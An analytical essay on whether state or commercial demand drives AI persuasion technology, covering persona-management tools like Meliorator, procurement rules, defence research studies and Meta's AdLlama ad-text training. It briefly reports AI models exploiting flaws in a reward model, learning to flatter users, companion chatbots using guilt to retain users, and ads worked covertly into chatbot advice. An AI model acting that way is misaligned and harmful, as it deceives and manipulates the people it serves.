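# Government demand and the development of AI persuasion technology

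## What governments buy and how their demand could drive a technology

AI persuasion technology is software that helps its users change what other people believe or do. Advertisers, political campaigns and social media companies pay for it. So do armed forces, intelligence agencies and propaganda departments, which use it to run false online identities, model audiences and automate campaigns. Much of the software is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military or intelligence uses. For example, a program that predicts which message will sell a car may also predict which will discourage a soldier.

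That overlap makes it hard to tell whose spending advances the technology. State demand covers government research grants, contracts and purchases. Commercial demand is spending by private buyers, chiefly advertisers, platforms and makers of consumer AI. The difference matters to anyone who wants to restrain the trade through export controls (rules requiring a government licence before listed goods, software or knowledge go abroad) or usage policies (an AI supplier's terms on what customers may not do with its models). Restraint by governments could slow the development of the riskier abilities if government demand is speeding it up, but would mostly change who uses those abilities if private buyers would have paid for them at about the same time anyway.

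### Persuasion, manipulation and influence operations

Scholars disagree about what "persuasion" covers. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, defines influence as any change brought about in someone's beliefs or behaviour. It defines persuasion as influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person could in principle resist, which excludes threats. Rational persuasion is the honest form and appeals openly to reason and evidence. Manipulation works covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions, and deception is manipulation that plants a false belief.

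*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) points out that playing on people's emotions can manipulate them into acting without making them believe anything untrue. It also concedes that the line between honest and manipulative persuasion is hard to maintain in practice. For example, a fitness coach might cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session.

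A persuasion capability is a system's ability to change what people believe or do, by fair or deceptive means. This broad sense suits the study of government purchases because the same software can usually persuade people either way, though some philosophers reserve the word "persuasion" for honest influence. Even an accurate news item misleads readers about something important if the neighbour who seems to have posted it does not exist.

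*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry et al., 2023) defines influence operations as covert or deceptive efforts to sway a target audience. Military usage is wider. The US Pentagon describes its own version as operations that convey selected information to foreign audiences to influence their emotions, motives and reasoning, and ultimately their behaviour, a description that does not require a hidden sponsor. An influence operation, then, is an organised effort to shift the views or behaviour of a chosen audience, often with its sponsor hidden.

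In 2010 the Pentagon changed its name for this work from "psychological operations" (PSYOP) to "military information support operations" (MISO), partly to shed the older term's bad associations. The Department of War restored the old name in December 2025 with *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025). The two names mean the same thing, and MISO still appears in US statutes and in documents from the fifteen years between.

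### Three kinds of tool

Persona management software lets one operator run many false online identities consistently. Each identity needs a name, a face, an email address and a history of posts that fit together, and maintaining hundreds of them by hand is slow. In 2024 the US Justice Department exposed a Russian system of this kind called Meliorator. A deputy editor at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had led its development since 2022. In early 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a private intelligence organisation with the Kremlin's approval and money, and its members had access to the software. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Russian state-sponsored media organization leverages AI-enhanced “Meliorator” software*, operators managed the personas from a panel called Brigadir and spread messages through them with a tool called Taras. One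 persona, presented as a Minneapolis resident, posted videos of Vladimir Putin. US investigators obtained authority to search 968 accounts on X.

Audience modelling uses data to describe, group or simulate people and so predict which messages will persuade them. Commercial and political advertisers have long tailored messages to people's age, sex or personality, though some studies find that tailoring adds little. A newer method, which Jones and Bergen call a digital focus group, uses a language model in place of the audience. The campaigner instructs the model to answer as, say, rural pensioners or young conscripts would, tests draft messages on it, and keeps the ones that do best. Governments have also funded audience research. For example, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the *SMISC* programme to model communities and narratives on social media.

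Automated influence is the use of software that monitors discussion and writes, targets or posts messages with little human work. For example, a program might watch a forum for posts about an election, write a different reply to each one, and carry on the conversation when somebody answers. Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to make such campaigns cheaper to run and harder to detect. Investigators often found older campaigns because the operators reused the same text, but a model can word every message differently. It can also write fluently for an audience whose language or culture the propagandist barely knows.

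The categories overlap in real products. Meliorator was persona management software, but it also automated some of the work of creating accounts and spreading messages.

### How a government pays

US rules separate the forms of payment in unusual detail, so they make a convenient guide.

Under the United States Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), an agency uses a grant when its main aim is to support or stimulate an activity that serves a public purpose, and a procurement contract when it wants property or services for the government's direct use. If the agency expects to be substantially involved in the work, it signs a cooperative agreement instead of a grant. Agencies can also fund research through contracts, for example by issuing a broad agency announcement, which describes a problem and invites proposals that may take quite different approaches.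 Grants, cooperative agreements and research contracts can all create a capability, because the money pays for knowledge that nobody yet has.

Agencies sometimes publish a notice just to ask what vendors can offer, as the US Air Force did in 2010 for software to run false personas. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *15.201 Exchanges with industry before receipt of proposals*, an agency may issue a request for information when it has no present intention of awarding a contract, and the replies are not offers it could accept. A notice is therefore good evidence that some office was interested, but not that it bought anything. The notice creates no capability directly, but it might prompt a firm to start building in the hope of a sale, which would leave little trace.

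Governments can also pay for development, which the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul* defines as the systematic use of scientific and technical knowledge to design, build or test a potential new or improved product to meet specific performance requirements. Because the buyer sets those requirements, a development contract is the form of payment most likely to produce a tool that the market would not have produced on its own. The Pentagon also pays for prototypes through "other transactions", agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Pentagon committed over $16 billion to such prototypes in fiscal year 2024, across all types of technology. The Pentagon does not know how many of them led directly to production awards.

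Finally, a government can buy a finished commercial product. The *Commercial Product and Service Definition* from the DCMA, the Pentagon's contract management agency, covers products of a type that the public or private organisations customarily use for non-governmental purposes, and that a seller has already sold or offered to the public. Almost by definition, the first version of such a product existed before the government bought it, so the purchase spreads an existing capability to new users.

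Buying a finished product may also improve the technology over time, since the revenue pays for the next version. The closest evidence comes from facial recognition. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied Chinese firms that sold it to the police, and found that winning politically motivated contracts led the firms to produce more new software, including for commercial customers. A companion study, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, suggests one reason: firms that serve the state often gain access to government data, and can reuse the data and the trained algorithms in other products. The 2023 study describes the new software as generally minor inventions rather than major breakthroughs. Government purchases of finished products can therefore lead to improvements, though these fall short of a new ability.

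### What it means to drive a technology

A government can be an early, rich and enthusiastic buyer and still make no difference to when a technology arrives. "Driving" is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and the natural measure is a delay:

delay = date of arrival without the buyer − date of arrival with the buyer

Suppose a persuasion tool appeared in 2024 and would have taken until 2030 without government money. State demand then brought it forward by six years. But if a marketing firm would have built it by the following spring anyway, state demand made little difference, however large the contracts were. State demand can also delay progress, because government work might absorb engineers who would otherwise have made faster progress on something else. Beraja, Kao and colleagues raise this possibility for Chinese AI firms.

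If governments and advertisers would each have paid for a tool on their own, removing either buyer would not delay it, though removing both might delay it for years. Neither is then the only driver, and restraint by one achieves little. A capability may also emerge without anyone having ordered it. Goldstein and colleagues say they could not predict which new powers of influence would emerge as a side effect of well-intentioned general research, or whether propagandists would do better to engineer their own models. Propagandists might do this through post-training, which is further training of a finished language model to make it behave in a desired way, such as persuading better. Spending on persuasion matters little for capabilities that emerge from general progress, but much more for those that need special post-training, because someone must be willing to pay for it.

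Nobody can rerun history without the Pentagon or without Google, so the delay has to be inferred. Four questions help.

1. *Who paid first?* A government that paid years before anyone else may have brought the technology forward. A lead of a few months suggests that others were already on the way.
2. *Who paid more?* Larger sums usually buy faster progress, provided they go to the capability in question. Money spent on placing advertisements is not money spent on research into persuasion, and a defence budget line for "information operations" may pay mostly for salaries and radio transmitters.
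3. *Did the buyer want something no one else wanted?* This is probably the most telling of the four, because a tool with only one willing customer would have waited longest without that customer. An advertiser normally wants people to remember the brand, whereas the invented man from Minneapolis was useful only as long as nobody knew who ran him. Even so, fraudsters and sellers of fake reviews also want concealment, so it takes some checking to show that a state is alone in wanting a thing.
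4. *Did the results spread to other users?* A secret tool that never leaves the agency adds to that agency's power and does little for the technology at large. Published papers, resold products and engineers who change jobs carry results outward. US agencies are supposed to share the results of research contracts with the private sector, within the limits of national security.

Views on what drives AI persuasion technology tend to fall into three groups. The first is that state demand leads, because governments pay for covert and coercive uses that private buyers would not fund, and the results then spread to wider use. The second is that commercial demand leads, because private buyers spend so much more on shaping behaviour that governments mostly adapt what the market has already made. The third, common among military planners, is that armed forces must automate influence because their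 rivals already do, and that holding back would leave a country exposed without slowing anything down. This third view is about what governments should do, so it is compatible with either of the others.

### Why public records are an incomplete sample

Much of the evidence on state demand comes from procurement records, and the best of these are American. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 4.6* requires agencies to enter their unclassified purchases above a small threshold in a public database, the Federal Procurement Data System. But agencies leave out contracts whose entries would contain classified information, and they can leave out others if reporting them would compromise national security. They also don't have to report grants or other transactions, although some of these appear elsewhere because a separate law makes data on unclassified awards public. The database has no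 reports on subcontractors, so a small company that writes persona software for a large defence contractor may never appear in it. If naming a supplier could endanger the mission, the contracting officer may enter a generic code instead of the supplier's own.

The Pentagon adds restrictions of its own. Its supplementary guidance, the DFARS PGI's *PGI 204.6*, delays public access to an entry until 90 days after the contract is signed and keeps contracts that are themselves classified out of the database. The entries that do appear are not wholly reliable either. Only about half of the agencies GAO (2025) reviewed confirmed that they had certified the quality of their procurement data. Public announcements of large awards may also become rarer. According to the National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026), US regulators proposed in June 2026 to stop requiring them, though agencies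 would still have to post the awards on the government's contracting website.

These gaps are larger for some kinds of spending than for others. A request for information has to be public to draw responses, and a subscription to a commercial monitoring service is seldom worth classifying, but a contract to develop a covert tool is much more likely to be secret. The public record therefore probably overrepresents notices and off-the-shelf purchases and understates the spending most able to create new technology. However, secrecy makes a tool less likely to spread, since outsiders find it harder to copy one they have never heard of. Private spending is also hard to see because companies do not publish what they spend on making a product more persuasive.

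The evidence from outside the United States is even patchier. The studies of Chinese facial recognition could draw on a large body of government contracts, but the public learned who paid for Meliorator from affidavits in an American investigation, and evidence of that kind covers only operations that were detected.

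## The view that state demand leads

Some people think governments drive the riskier persuasion capabilities by paying for tools that companies avoid, even if governments don't spend the most overall. Some of them, who worry mainly about AI risk, point out that armies have studied morale, recruitment and deception for centuries. They also point out that the Pentagon learned how much public opinion could hurt it during the Vietnam War, when campus protests cut off much of its access to scientists. They expect armed forces to want AI for information warfare whether or not anyone has built a business on it.

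Emma Briant, a scholar of propaganda and political communication at Monash University, argued in evidence to the UK Parliament that government policy had encouraged a trade in data-driven propaganda (*Written evidence submitted by Dr Emma L Briant*, 2021). She had already spent a decade researching the British defence contractor SCL Group when its offshoot Cambridge Analytica became notorious in 2018 for buying data on millions of Facebook users.

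### Why states might pay for what companies avoid

The argument starts from the state's need for concealment. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, criticised the US military's interest in software that creates convincing fake people online: "There are no legitimate use cases besides deception."

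Some military demands have no civilian counterpart. In The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025), Andrew Lohn, formerly of the US National Security Council, gave the example of convincing foreign soldiers that a raid will come by helicopter on Wednesday morning when it will really come by boat on Tuesday night. But he offered it as a use that would not be especially worrying. Swaying whole populations alarms people more, and political campaigns want to do that too. The uses that only states want are therefore not necessarily the most dangerous ones.

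States can also fund a technology before it looks profitable. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) describes the defence market as narrow because it has a single buyer, but one that may tolerate a lot of risk and has immense purchasing power if a product succeeds. The Pentagon is the world's largest single investor in research and development, and accounts for about 60% of US government spending on it. Its research contracts also offer the possibility of a bigger sale later, perhaps without competition, which gives firms a reason to invest their own money. A start-up with an untested idea for simulating a foreign population might find no other customer willing to wait for results.

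A buyer that tolerates risk will sometimes keep paying after a failure. In 2022 researchers exposed a network of fake Twitter and Facebook accounts that US Central Command had used to promote bogus news articles. The network had attracted little engagement and it embarrassed the Pentagon, yet by 2025 US Special Operations Command was looking for AI to run influence campaigns on a larger scale. A company would probably have fired the agency responsible. This tolerance helps risky projects survive, including bad ones. Briant argues that secrecy lets poor work continue without evaluation while officials talk about innovation. An advertiser can test two messages and compare sales within days, whereas a military unit may never learn whether a reader abroad changed their mind. Military money may therefore buy less progress than the same sum spent on advertising.

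Secrecy also removes public pressure. In 2024 Reuters revealed that the Pentagon had run a clandestine social media campaign against China's Sinovac vaccine. Its posts called the vaccine fake, although the World Health Organization described it as safe and effective. A drug company that did this to a competitor would have had to fear regulators, shareholders and the competitor's lawyers.

In *Persuasion Tools*, an essay labelled as speculation, Kokotajlo (2020) suggests why removing such pressure could affect timing. Perhaps people could already build stronger persuasion tools but hold back because the work is risky or seems wrong. As costs fall, someone eventually goes ahead, and richer organisations then rush to build better versions. Kokotajlo calls the stock of untried possibilities an "overhang". Kokotajlo doesn't say that a government would go first, but the essay's example of someone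 who did try a repugnant method of persuasion, in this case drugs, is MKULTRA, the CIA's secret Cold War programme of mind-control experiments.

The last step concerns rivals. Khlaaf argues that American use of invented people will embolden other armed forces to do the same. If that is right, one government's purchase has a multiplied effect. Suppose each dollar of spending leads rivals to spend *r* dollars in reply, and their spending provokes the same reaction in turn. Provided *r* is less than 1, the total is

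1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

so with *r* at 0.5, the first dollar turns into two. Nobody seems to have measured *r* for persuasion tools. It might be small, because governments may prepare for the worst whatever their rivals actually buy. Brookings (2023) advised armed forces to assume that rivals would have access to convincing deepfakes. A government that already assumes this has little reason to react when a rival signs one more contract. Some of the reaction would also go into checking whether messages are authentic, which does not make anyone more persuasive.

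### From defence contractor to election campaign

SCL is the best-known case of military persuasion methods reaching civilian politics. By Briant's account, it drew on research by DARPA and by DSTL, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, to develop behavioural influence methods for defence, then sold those methods to political campaigns around the world. Its main clients were NATO and the defence departments of NATO member states, according to openDemocracy. Public money therefore appears to have paid for research that a contractor turned into a service and later sold to private buyers.

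Briant blames governments for speeding up the influence trade, both through the original funding and through weak regulation. Influence firms work for commercial, political and national security clients at once, and Britain did little to regulate them or to make them disclose what they sell and to whom.

The case is weaker as evidence about timing. The same openDemocracy article says that politics mattered to SCL's work far earlier than many people had thought, so the company may not have moved neatly from military work to elections. Its later methods also depended on commercial inventions. In 2016 Cambridge Analytica tested frightening messages on hundreds of thousands of Americans to see how anxious people responded, then uploaded a list of the most anxious to Facebook. It used custom audiences, a feature that Facebook had built to sell advertising and that lets any advertiser target its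 own list of people. Briant says that the rapid growth of social media made this kind of targeting possible. Defence research may have supplied ideas about changing behaviour, but the data and the means of delivery came from companies. It is hard to say how long a purely commercial Cambridge Analytica would have taken to appear, and Briant's argument is more about who bears responsibility than about how much governments sped up the technology.

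### Does defence research money add to private research or replace it?

Supporters of defence research can point to jet engines, radar, GPS and the internet, but these successes don't show what would have happened without the military. Defence projects might hire scarce engineers away from private ones, in which case total research would barely grow.

*The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) examines which effect is larger, using data on individual French firms and on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The data in a 2019 draft covered 26 industries over 23 years, and French firms from 1980 to 2015.

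A simple comparison would mislead, because governments may put money into industries that were about to grow anyway. The economists therefore calculated how much defence research money each industry would have received if its share of the national total had stayed fixed:

predicted defence research = industry's fixed share × national defence research budget

The national budget moves with wars, elections and terrorist attacks, which have little to do with any one industry's prospects. For example, US defence research spending rose by 52% between 2001 and 2004, after the September 11 attacks. Aerospace depends heavily on defence money and textiles hardly at all, so aerospace gained far more. If private research then rises more in industries like aerospace than in industries like textiles, the defence money is probably the cause. Economists call this an instrumental variable method, which uses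 an outside shock to separate cause from coincidence.

In the published version, they found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to 5% to 6% more privately funded research in the same industry or firm. The draft put the figure at 4.3% and gave the example of US aerospace in 2002, where about $3.0 billion of defence research led to roughly $1.6 billion of additional private research. Employment of researchers rose too, so the extra money did not just go to higher wages. The benefits also crossed borders, so more US defence spending on chemicals research, for instance, would raise private chemicals research in Germany.

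This supports the general idea that defence money speeds up technology. I would not carry the number over to persuasion software, though,

 because the percentages depend on the relative size of the two budgets. The private money that each extra public dollar brings in is

elasticity × (private research ÷ government-funded research)

where the elasticity is the percentage rise in private research for each 1% rise in public research, or about 0.5. In the aerospace example this works out at roughly 54 cents. In a field where companies already spent fifty times as much as the government, the same elasticity would imply $25 of private research for every public dollar, which is hard to believe. Persuasion software depends on language models and advertising technology, so it probably resembles that field more than it resembles aerospace.

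Persuasion software is also a small part of several industries, so the effect on it could differ greatly from an average across whole industries. The estimates cover research funding, not an agency's subscription to a finished product. Secrecy would also limit any benefit to civilian firms, since a covert persona system is more secret than most aircraft parts. Finally, more spending on research does not translate directly into earlier arrival. The draft's estimates of the effect on productivity are modest. If defence research in an industry rises by one percentage point of the industry's value added, annual productivity growth rises from, say, 2% to 2.1%.

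The Air Force programme that Howell and colleagues studied bears more directly on the argument from special wants, because it let them compare tools the military specified with tools firms proposed. The programme awards research money to small businesses. In its conventional competitions, the Air Force described a narrow need, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In its open competitions, firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. The researchers studied 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won before, comparing those that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost.

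Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of a later military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, of venture capital investment by 12 points and of a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these, but it made firms more likely to win another award from the same programme.

The Air Force programme is a problem for the view that states lead. If governments matter because they ask for unusual things, specifying those things should produce new technology, but the military got more by letting firms adapt what they were already developing for private markets. A defender of the view can answer that the programme funds no classified work. A firm that built a secret system for running false identities would be unlikely to patent it or show it to venture capitalists, so measures based on patents and venture capital could miss the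 tools at issue. This is a fair reply, but it means the view depends on projects that outsiders cannot examine.

### Wish lists and borrowed technology

Much of the public evidence about what armed forces want comes from requests to vendors, which do not show that anyone built or bought the tool. A 2023 Special Operations Command document mentioned deepfakes, but according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, it was soliciting commercial bids to fill future capability gaps. This suggests that the command did not already have a good deepfake system.

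Some of the requests also follow commercial research by years. In its 2024 wish list, the command expressed interest in software similar to StyleGAN, a program for generating faces that the chip company Nvidia had released in 2019. Within a year of that release, The Intercept reports, Facebook said it had removed a network of accounts that used the technology for false profile pictures.

Defence innovation more broadly has a similar problem. Howell and colleagues find that the quality of innovation at the largest US defence contractors has declined relative to the private sector over recent decades, even as the contractors' profits grew. The Pentagon has responded by courting start-ups that already sell to private customers.

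Writers on AI risk who expect armies to want persuasion tools also expect companies to play a large part in creating them. One argument is that the biggest technology firms are best placed to do the research, because they can watch how billions of people react to what appears on their screens, and that intelligence agencies then exploit the results, partly by hiring from the same firms. Kokotajlo also expected persuasion tools to benefit especially from progress in language modelling. If so, an army may be eager to buy these tools even though it did little to speed up their development.

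The remaining case is strongest for concealment. The 2024 request went beyond what StyleGAN could do. It called for video of people who do not exist, in invented surroundings that social media algorithms could not detect as false. Nvidia had no obvious reason to work on evading detection, and a government might be the first to pay for it. But academic and private researchers have been competing to make undetectable deepfakes, and to detect them, since soon after StyleGAN appeared. Fraudsters also have reason to want such deepfakes, because many government services now ask applicants for a selfie video to prove that they are real.

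## The view that commercial demand leads

In 2021 a researcher worried about risks from AI roughly compared who might pay for persuasive software. Digital advertising was worth about $400 billion in 2020, and propaganda perhaps tens of billions a year. The propaganda figure was a guess, because no estimate of global spending looked reliable. Even so, the gap was a reason to expect that persuasive AI would find most of its customers in business.

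People who think commerce leads argue from this gap. They point out that companies profit from every small improvement, and that persuasion suits machine learning unusually well because feedback comes quickly. A person who sees an advertisement usually clicks on it within seconds or not at all, whereas the developer of an AI that gives companies strategic advice might wait years to learn whether the advice was good.

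### The money on each side

The commercial market has grown a lot since. WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) put global advertising revenue at $1.3 trillion for 2026. WPP Media's *This Year Next Year December 2025* (2025) had put the 2025 figure at $1.14 trillion. WPP Media, part of the advertising group WPP, has since raised its 2026 growth forecast from 8.9% to 11%. Another forecaster, Madison and Wall, also expects 11%, according to The Media Leader's *Social video to overtake TV amid ‘radical uncertainty’ in global ad market* (2026).

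WPP's total covers much more than the online advertising in the 2021 comparison. It includes television, audio, streaming, games, search and "commerce", but excludes US political advertising. According to AdExchanger's *WPP Raises Its Ad Growth Forecast Thanks To The AI Boom* (2025), the commerce category includes travel media and retail media (advertising space that retailers sell to brands on their own sites and apps). *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) cites a projection of $513 billion for online advertising alone in 2025.

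Military influence budgets are much harder to add up. The Pentagon's nearest category is information operations, which GAO's *Information Environment* (2021) describes as combined efforts to influence or disrupt adversaries' decisions while protecting one's own. These include public affairs work as well as military information support operations (MISO). GAO found in 2019 that the Pentagon had no investment framework for deciding which gaps in this work to fill first, according to HSToday. Even spending on equipment built for influence can be included in a larger total. HigherGov's *Other Items <$5M* describes a portable system that broadcasts to foreign audiences by radio, television and mobile networks. From fiscal year 2026, the system's funding moved into a general budget line called Warrior Systems.

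Some individual figures are public. Slides from SOF Week (2025), a convention for special operations forces and their suppliers, list a $39.3 million contract running from April 2023 to March 2027, or about $10 million a year. It pays for the equivalent of 69 full-time staff who advise commanders on foreign cultures, information operations and intelligence, so the money goes more to expertise than to software.

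The budget of US Special Operations Command limits what that command can spend on influence work. It requested $10.9 billion for operations and maintenance and $2.8 billion for procurement in fiscal year 2027, according to SOAA's *Special Operations Budget Increase Request Follows Successes*. Most of that money is unrelated to influence, but even the full amount would equal only about 1% of the world's advertising revenue. This compares only one American command with a global market, and other governments may spend a lot that they never publish. Famous campaigns can also be inexpensive, as when Russia reportedly spent $1.25 million a month on the Internet Research Agency's disinformation work during the 2016 US election.

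Little of the advertising revenue pays for research, but the research might not need much money. The 2021 comparison used $100 million of work, on top of general progress in AI, as a plausible scale for a serious attempt to build highly persuasive systems. That is less than a hundredth of 1% of this year's advertising revenue and less than 1% of what Special Operations Command requested, so a determined government could afford it too. The size of the market therefore can't show whether commercial or government demand leads. A buyer also needs people who can do the research and evidence about which messages work.

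A rich industry may lack the people to develop the AI it needs. Drug companies have enormous budgets, but DeepMind, an AI company, built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In advertising, the biggest sellers also develop AI. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon take 57.6% of advertising revenue outside China, according to WPP Media, and Alphabet owns DeepMind. These companies also have data on how their own users react.

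### How Meta trained a model on clicks

The best-documented case of a company using this evidence comes from Facebook. In November 2023 its owner, Meta, released a tool called Text Generation that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. A bookshop could enter a line inviting people to visit at the weekend, then choose which of several rewrites to run. The tool used a small version of Llama 2 Chat, a language model that Meta had made freely available. Meta had trained it to imitate a set of exemplary advertisements, so it learned what a good advertisement looked like but not which ones had worked.

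Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, used reinforcement learning to add that information. This method has a model produce many outputs, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The researchers needed a score that reflected how real people had behaved.

The researchers took their data from an older Facebook feature that let advertisers try several human-written texts for the same advertisement. The picture, title and target audience stayed the same, so a difference in clicks probably came from the text. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views. From these they made about 7 million pairs, each with two versions of the same advertisement, and marked the version with the higher click-through rate, which is the share of views that lead to a click.

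Next they trained a reward model, a second model that gives any advertising text a score. They assumed that the scores determine the odds as follows:

probability that text A beats text B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text one point ahead has a 73% chance. Training adjusted the scores until they predicted that the texts that had won were likely to win. The researchers also tried predicting each text's click-through rate directly, but this ranked similar texts less accurately.

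The finished reward model picked the winner in about 57% of new pairs, only slightly better than chance. Even with 7 million examples, it evidently could not predict most of what makes one wording beat another. But a slight edge can be worth having when a company applies it to hundreds of thousands of advertisements.

Finally, the language model wrote advertisements, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model to increase

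score − β × drift from the original model − α × length

where β and α set the size of the two penalties. The drift penalty discouraged the model from straying too far from normal writing, and the length penalty was there because the model tended to write too much. Even with the penalties, long training made the text repetitive or irrelevant while its score kept rising, probably because the model had started to exploit flaws in the reward model. The researchers dealt with this by choosing a version from before the quality fell, with help from a separate reward model and some human judges. They called the result AdLlama.

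### What happened when advertisers used it

The researchers tested AdLlama on 34,849 US advertisers for ten weeks, from February to April 2024. They randomly gave 17,217 of them AdLlama and the other 17,632 an improved version of the model that only imitated good advertisements. Nobody had to use the suggestions. The advertisers created about 640,000 versions of their advertisements. The researchers counted only clicks in Facebook's mobile feed on advertisements that asked for an immediate action, such as a purchase or a sign-up.

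Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than the others, roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. Consider an advertiser whose advertisements get 100,000 views:

extra clicks = views × old click-through rate × relative increase = 100,000 × 0.031 × 0.067 ≈ 208

The advertiser would get about 3,308 clicks instead of 3,100. If one click in fifty leads to a sale, and the extra visitors are as likely to buy as the others, the advertiser would make about four more sales. A single shop might not notice, but Meta can offer the same improvement to everyone who advertises with it.

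The trial is better evidence that the training helped than of how much it helped. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, or between 20 and 410 extra clicks in the example. When the researchers simply divided each group's total clicks by its total views, they got 3.04% and 3.44%, a rise of about 13%.

The trial also compared two AI models, so it doesn't show that AdLlama writes better than a person. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements, and Facebook's delivery system favours the versions that do best, so some of the gain in clicks may have come from the larger choice rather than from better writing.

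The customer matters more than the effect in judging who drives the technology. Here a company post-trained a language model on the reactions of enormous numbers of people to sell advertising to shops, restaurants and other businesses. It did not need a government buyer. Jiang and colleagues then published the method and suggested other uses for it, including public awareness campaigns on subjects such as vaccination. A health ministry or a propaganda department could take up that suggestion. But few government bodies have 7 million comparisons to train on, so a government that copied the method might get a much weaker tool.

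### Advertisements by models and by people

Two experiments do compare models with human writers. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) first tested advertisements tailored to personality, some aimed at people high in openness and others at people high in neuroticism. The 400 participants rated advertisements and then chose between a model's and a human expert's, shown side by side. They preferred the model's 51.1% of the time and the expert's 48.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

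The second experiment, with 800 participants, dropped the tailoring and used four general principles of persuasion: authority, consensus (other people like this product), cognition (making the message easy to process) and scarcity. This time participants preferred the models' advertisements by 59.1% to 40.9%. The models did best with authority, at 63.0%, and consensus, at 62.5%. Preference for an advertisement was 21.2 percentage points lower among participants who recognised it as AI-made, but participants still preferred the models' advertisements overall.

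Choosing the better of two advertisements in a survey is easier than spending money, so these results are weaker evidence about sales than about cost. If a model can match an expert for almost nothing, a business has a reason to use it even when the advertisements are no more persuasive. Even small shops can afford the tools, so commercial demand has a very broad base.

The results would also make sense if language models got better at persuasive writing simply as part of their general progress. People who think commercial demand leads can accept this, because consumers and businesses pay for much of that progress. Commercial demand would still drive the improvement in persuasion, though less directly.

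### Advertising inside chatbots

Advertisers are also starting to pay for that general progress. In June 2026 WPP Media predicted that advertising would be the main way to make consumer AI, including chat interfaces, affordable. It expected advertisers to spend $5.1 billion that year on generative search, in which an AI writes an answer to the user's question. By December it had raised that estimate to $9.8 billion, and it expected spending to reach $22.9 billion in 2027 and more than $120 billion by 2030 (Faisal, 2026, *AI Search Ads Will More Than Double to $22.9 Billion Next Year*).

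The 2030 figure is a forecast from a company whose business is advertising, and this year's amount is less than 1% of the market. But advertising in chatbots could create an incentive that ordinary advertising doesn't, because a chatbot can work a product into advice the user asked for, while a banner on a web page is separate from the article beside it. Meguellati and colleagues cite research in which people often failed to notice personalised advertisements in a chatbot's replies. When the chatbot disclosed the advertisements, people trusted it less and found them more intrusive.

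A chatbot company that labels advertisements clearly loses some of its users' trust, so it may prefer labels that people overlook. This incentive weakens the argument that only states would pay for concealment. The company would still hide less than a military persona does, because users know which company runs the chatbot.

Companies that earn money from advertising also want people to keep talking. A developer could train a model for this much as Meta trained for clicks, but reward longer conversations or a higher chance that the user returns the next day instead of the click-through rate. Jiang and colleagues say their method could extend to conversations, such as by training customer support agents on satisfaction scores. Such training can make a model persuasive without anyone intending it. If users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the model learns to flatter them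 and reinforce their existing beliefs.

The history of companion apps suggests that businesses will pay for emotional influence over individuals, and not just for catchier slogans. Microsoft began developing Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot with the personality of a teenage girl, in 2014, and wanted it to form an emotional connection with its users. Its Japanese version reportedly sold products far more effectively than coupons or ordinary advertising campaigns. By 2021 another companion app, Replika, was reportedly using guilt and game-like rewards to keep people talking.

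It is harder to tell how strongly the largest chatbot companies train for engagement today. Advertising revenue appears in forecasts and accounts, but companies seldom publish the exact rewards they use in training. Meta's paper is an exception, but it concerns a tool for writing advertisements, not a chatbot. The growth of advertising in chatbots is therefore good evidence that companies have a motive to train for engagement, but weaker evidence that they have done so.

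### Clicks, beliefs and false identities

People who think states lead can reply that clicking on an advertisement doesn't show that it changed someone's mind. They may have clicked out of curiosity, or because they already wanted the product. Even Meta's researchers used clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which were too rare to give a clear signal. People also disagree about how well advertising works, and some think careful studies show only tiny effects.

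There is better evidence that wording can change what people do with their money. *Marrying Pricing and Advertising with LLMs* (Barro, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a lender mailed offers to more than 50,000 former clients and randomly varied the interest rate and the content of the letter. Showing one example loan instead of four increased demand as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by two percentage points. But the recipients already knew the lender and some probably needed a loan, whereas a foreign army usually writes to people who have good reasons to distrust it.

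Researchers have also started to train models on results closer to a sale. Barro and colleagues mention one project that used predicted purchase rates along with measures of quality and variety. Their own system adjusts the text and the price together and learns from whether each buyer accepts the offer. So far they have tested it only on simulated buyers. Revenue rose by 5% to 6% in three of the four simulations. It rose by 56% in the other, entirely because the model learned to more often include the one feature that the simulated buyers rewarded.

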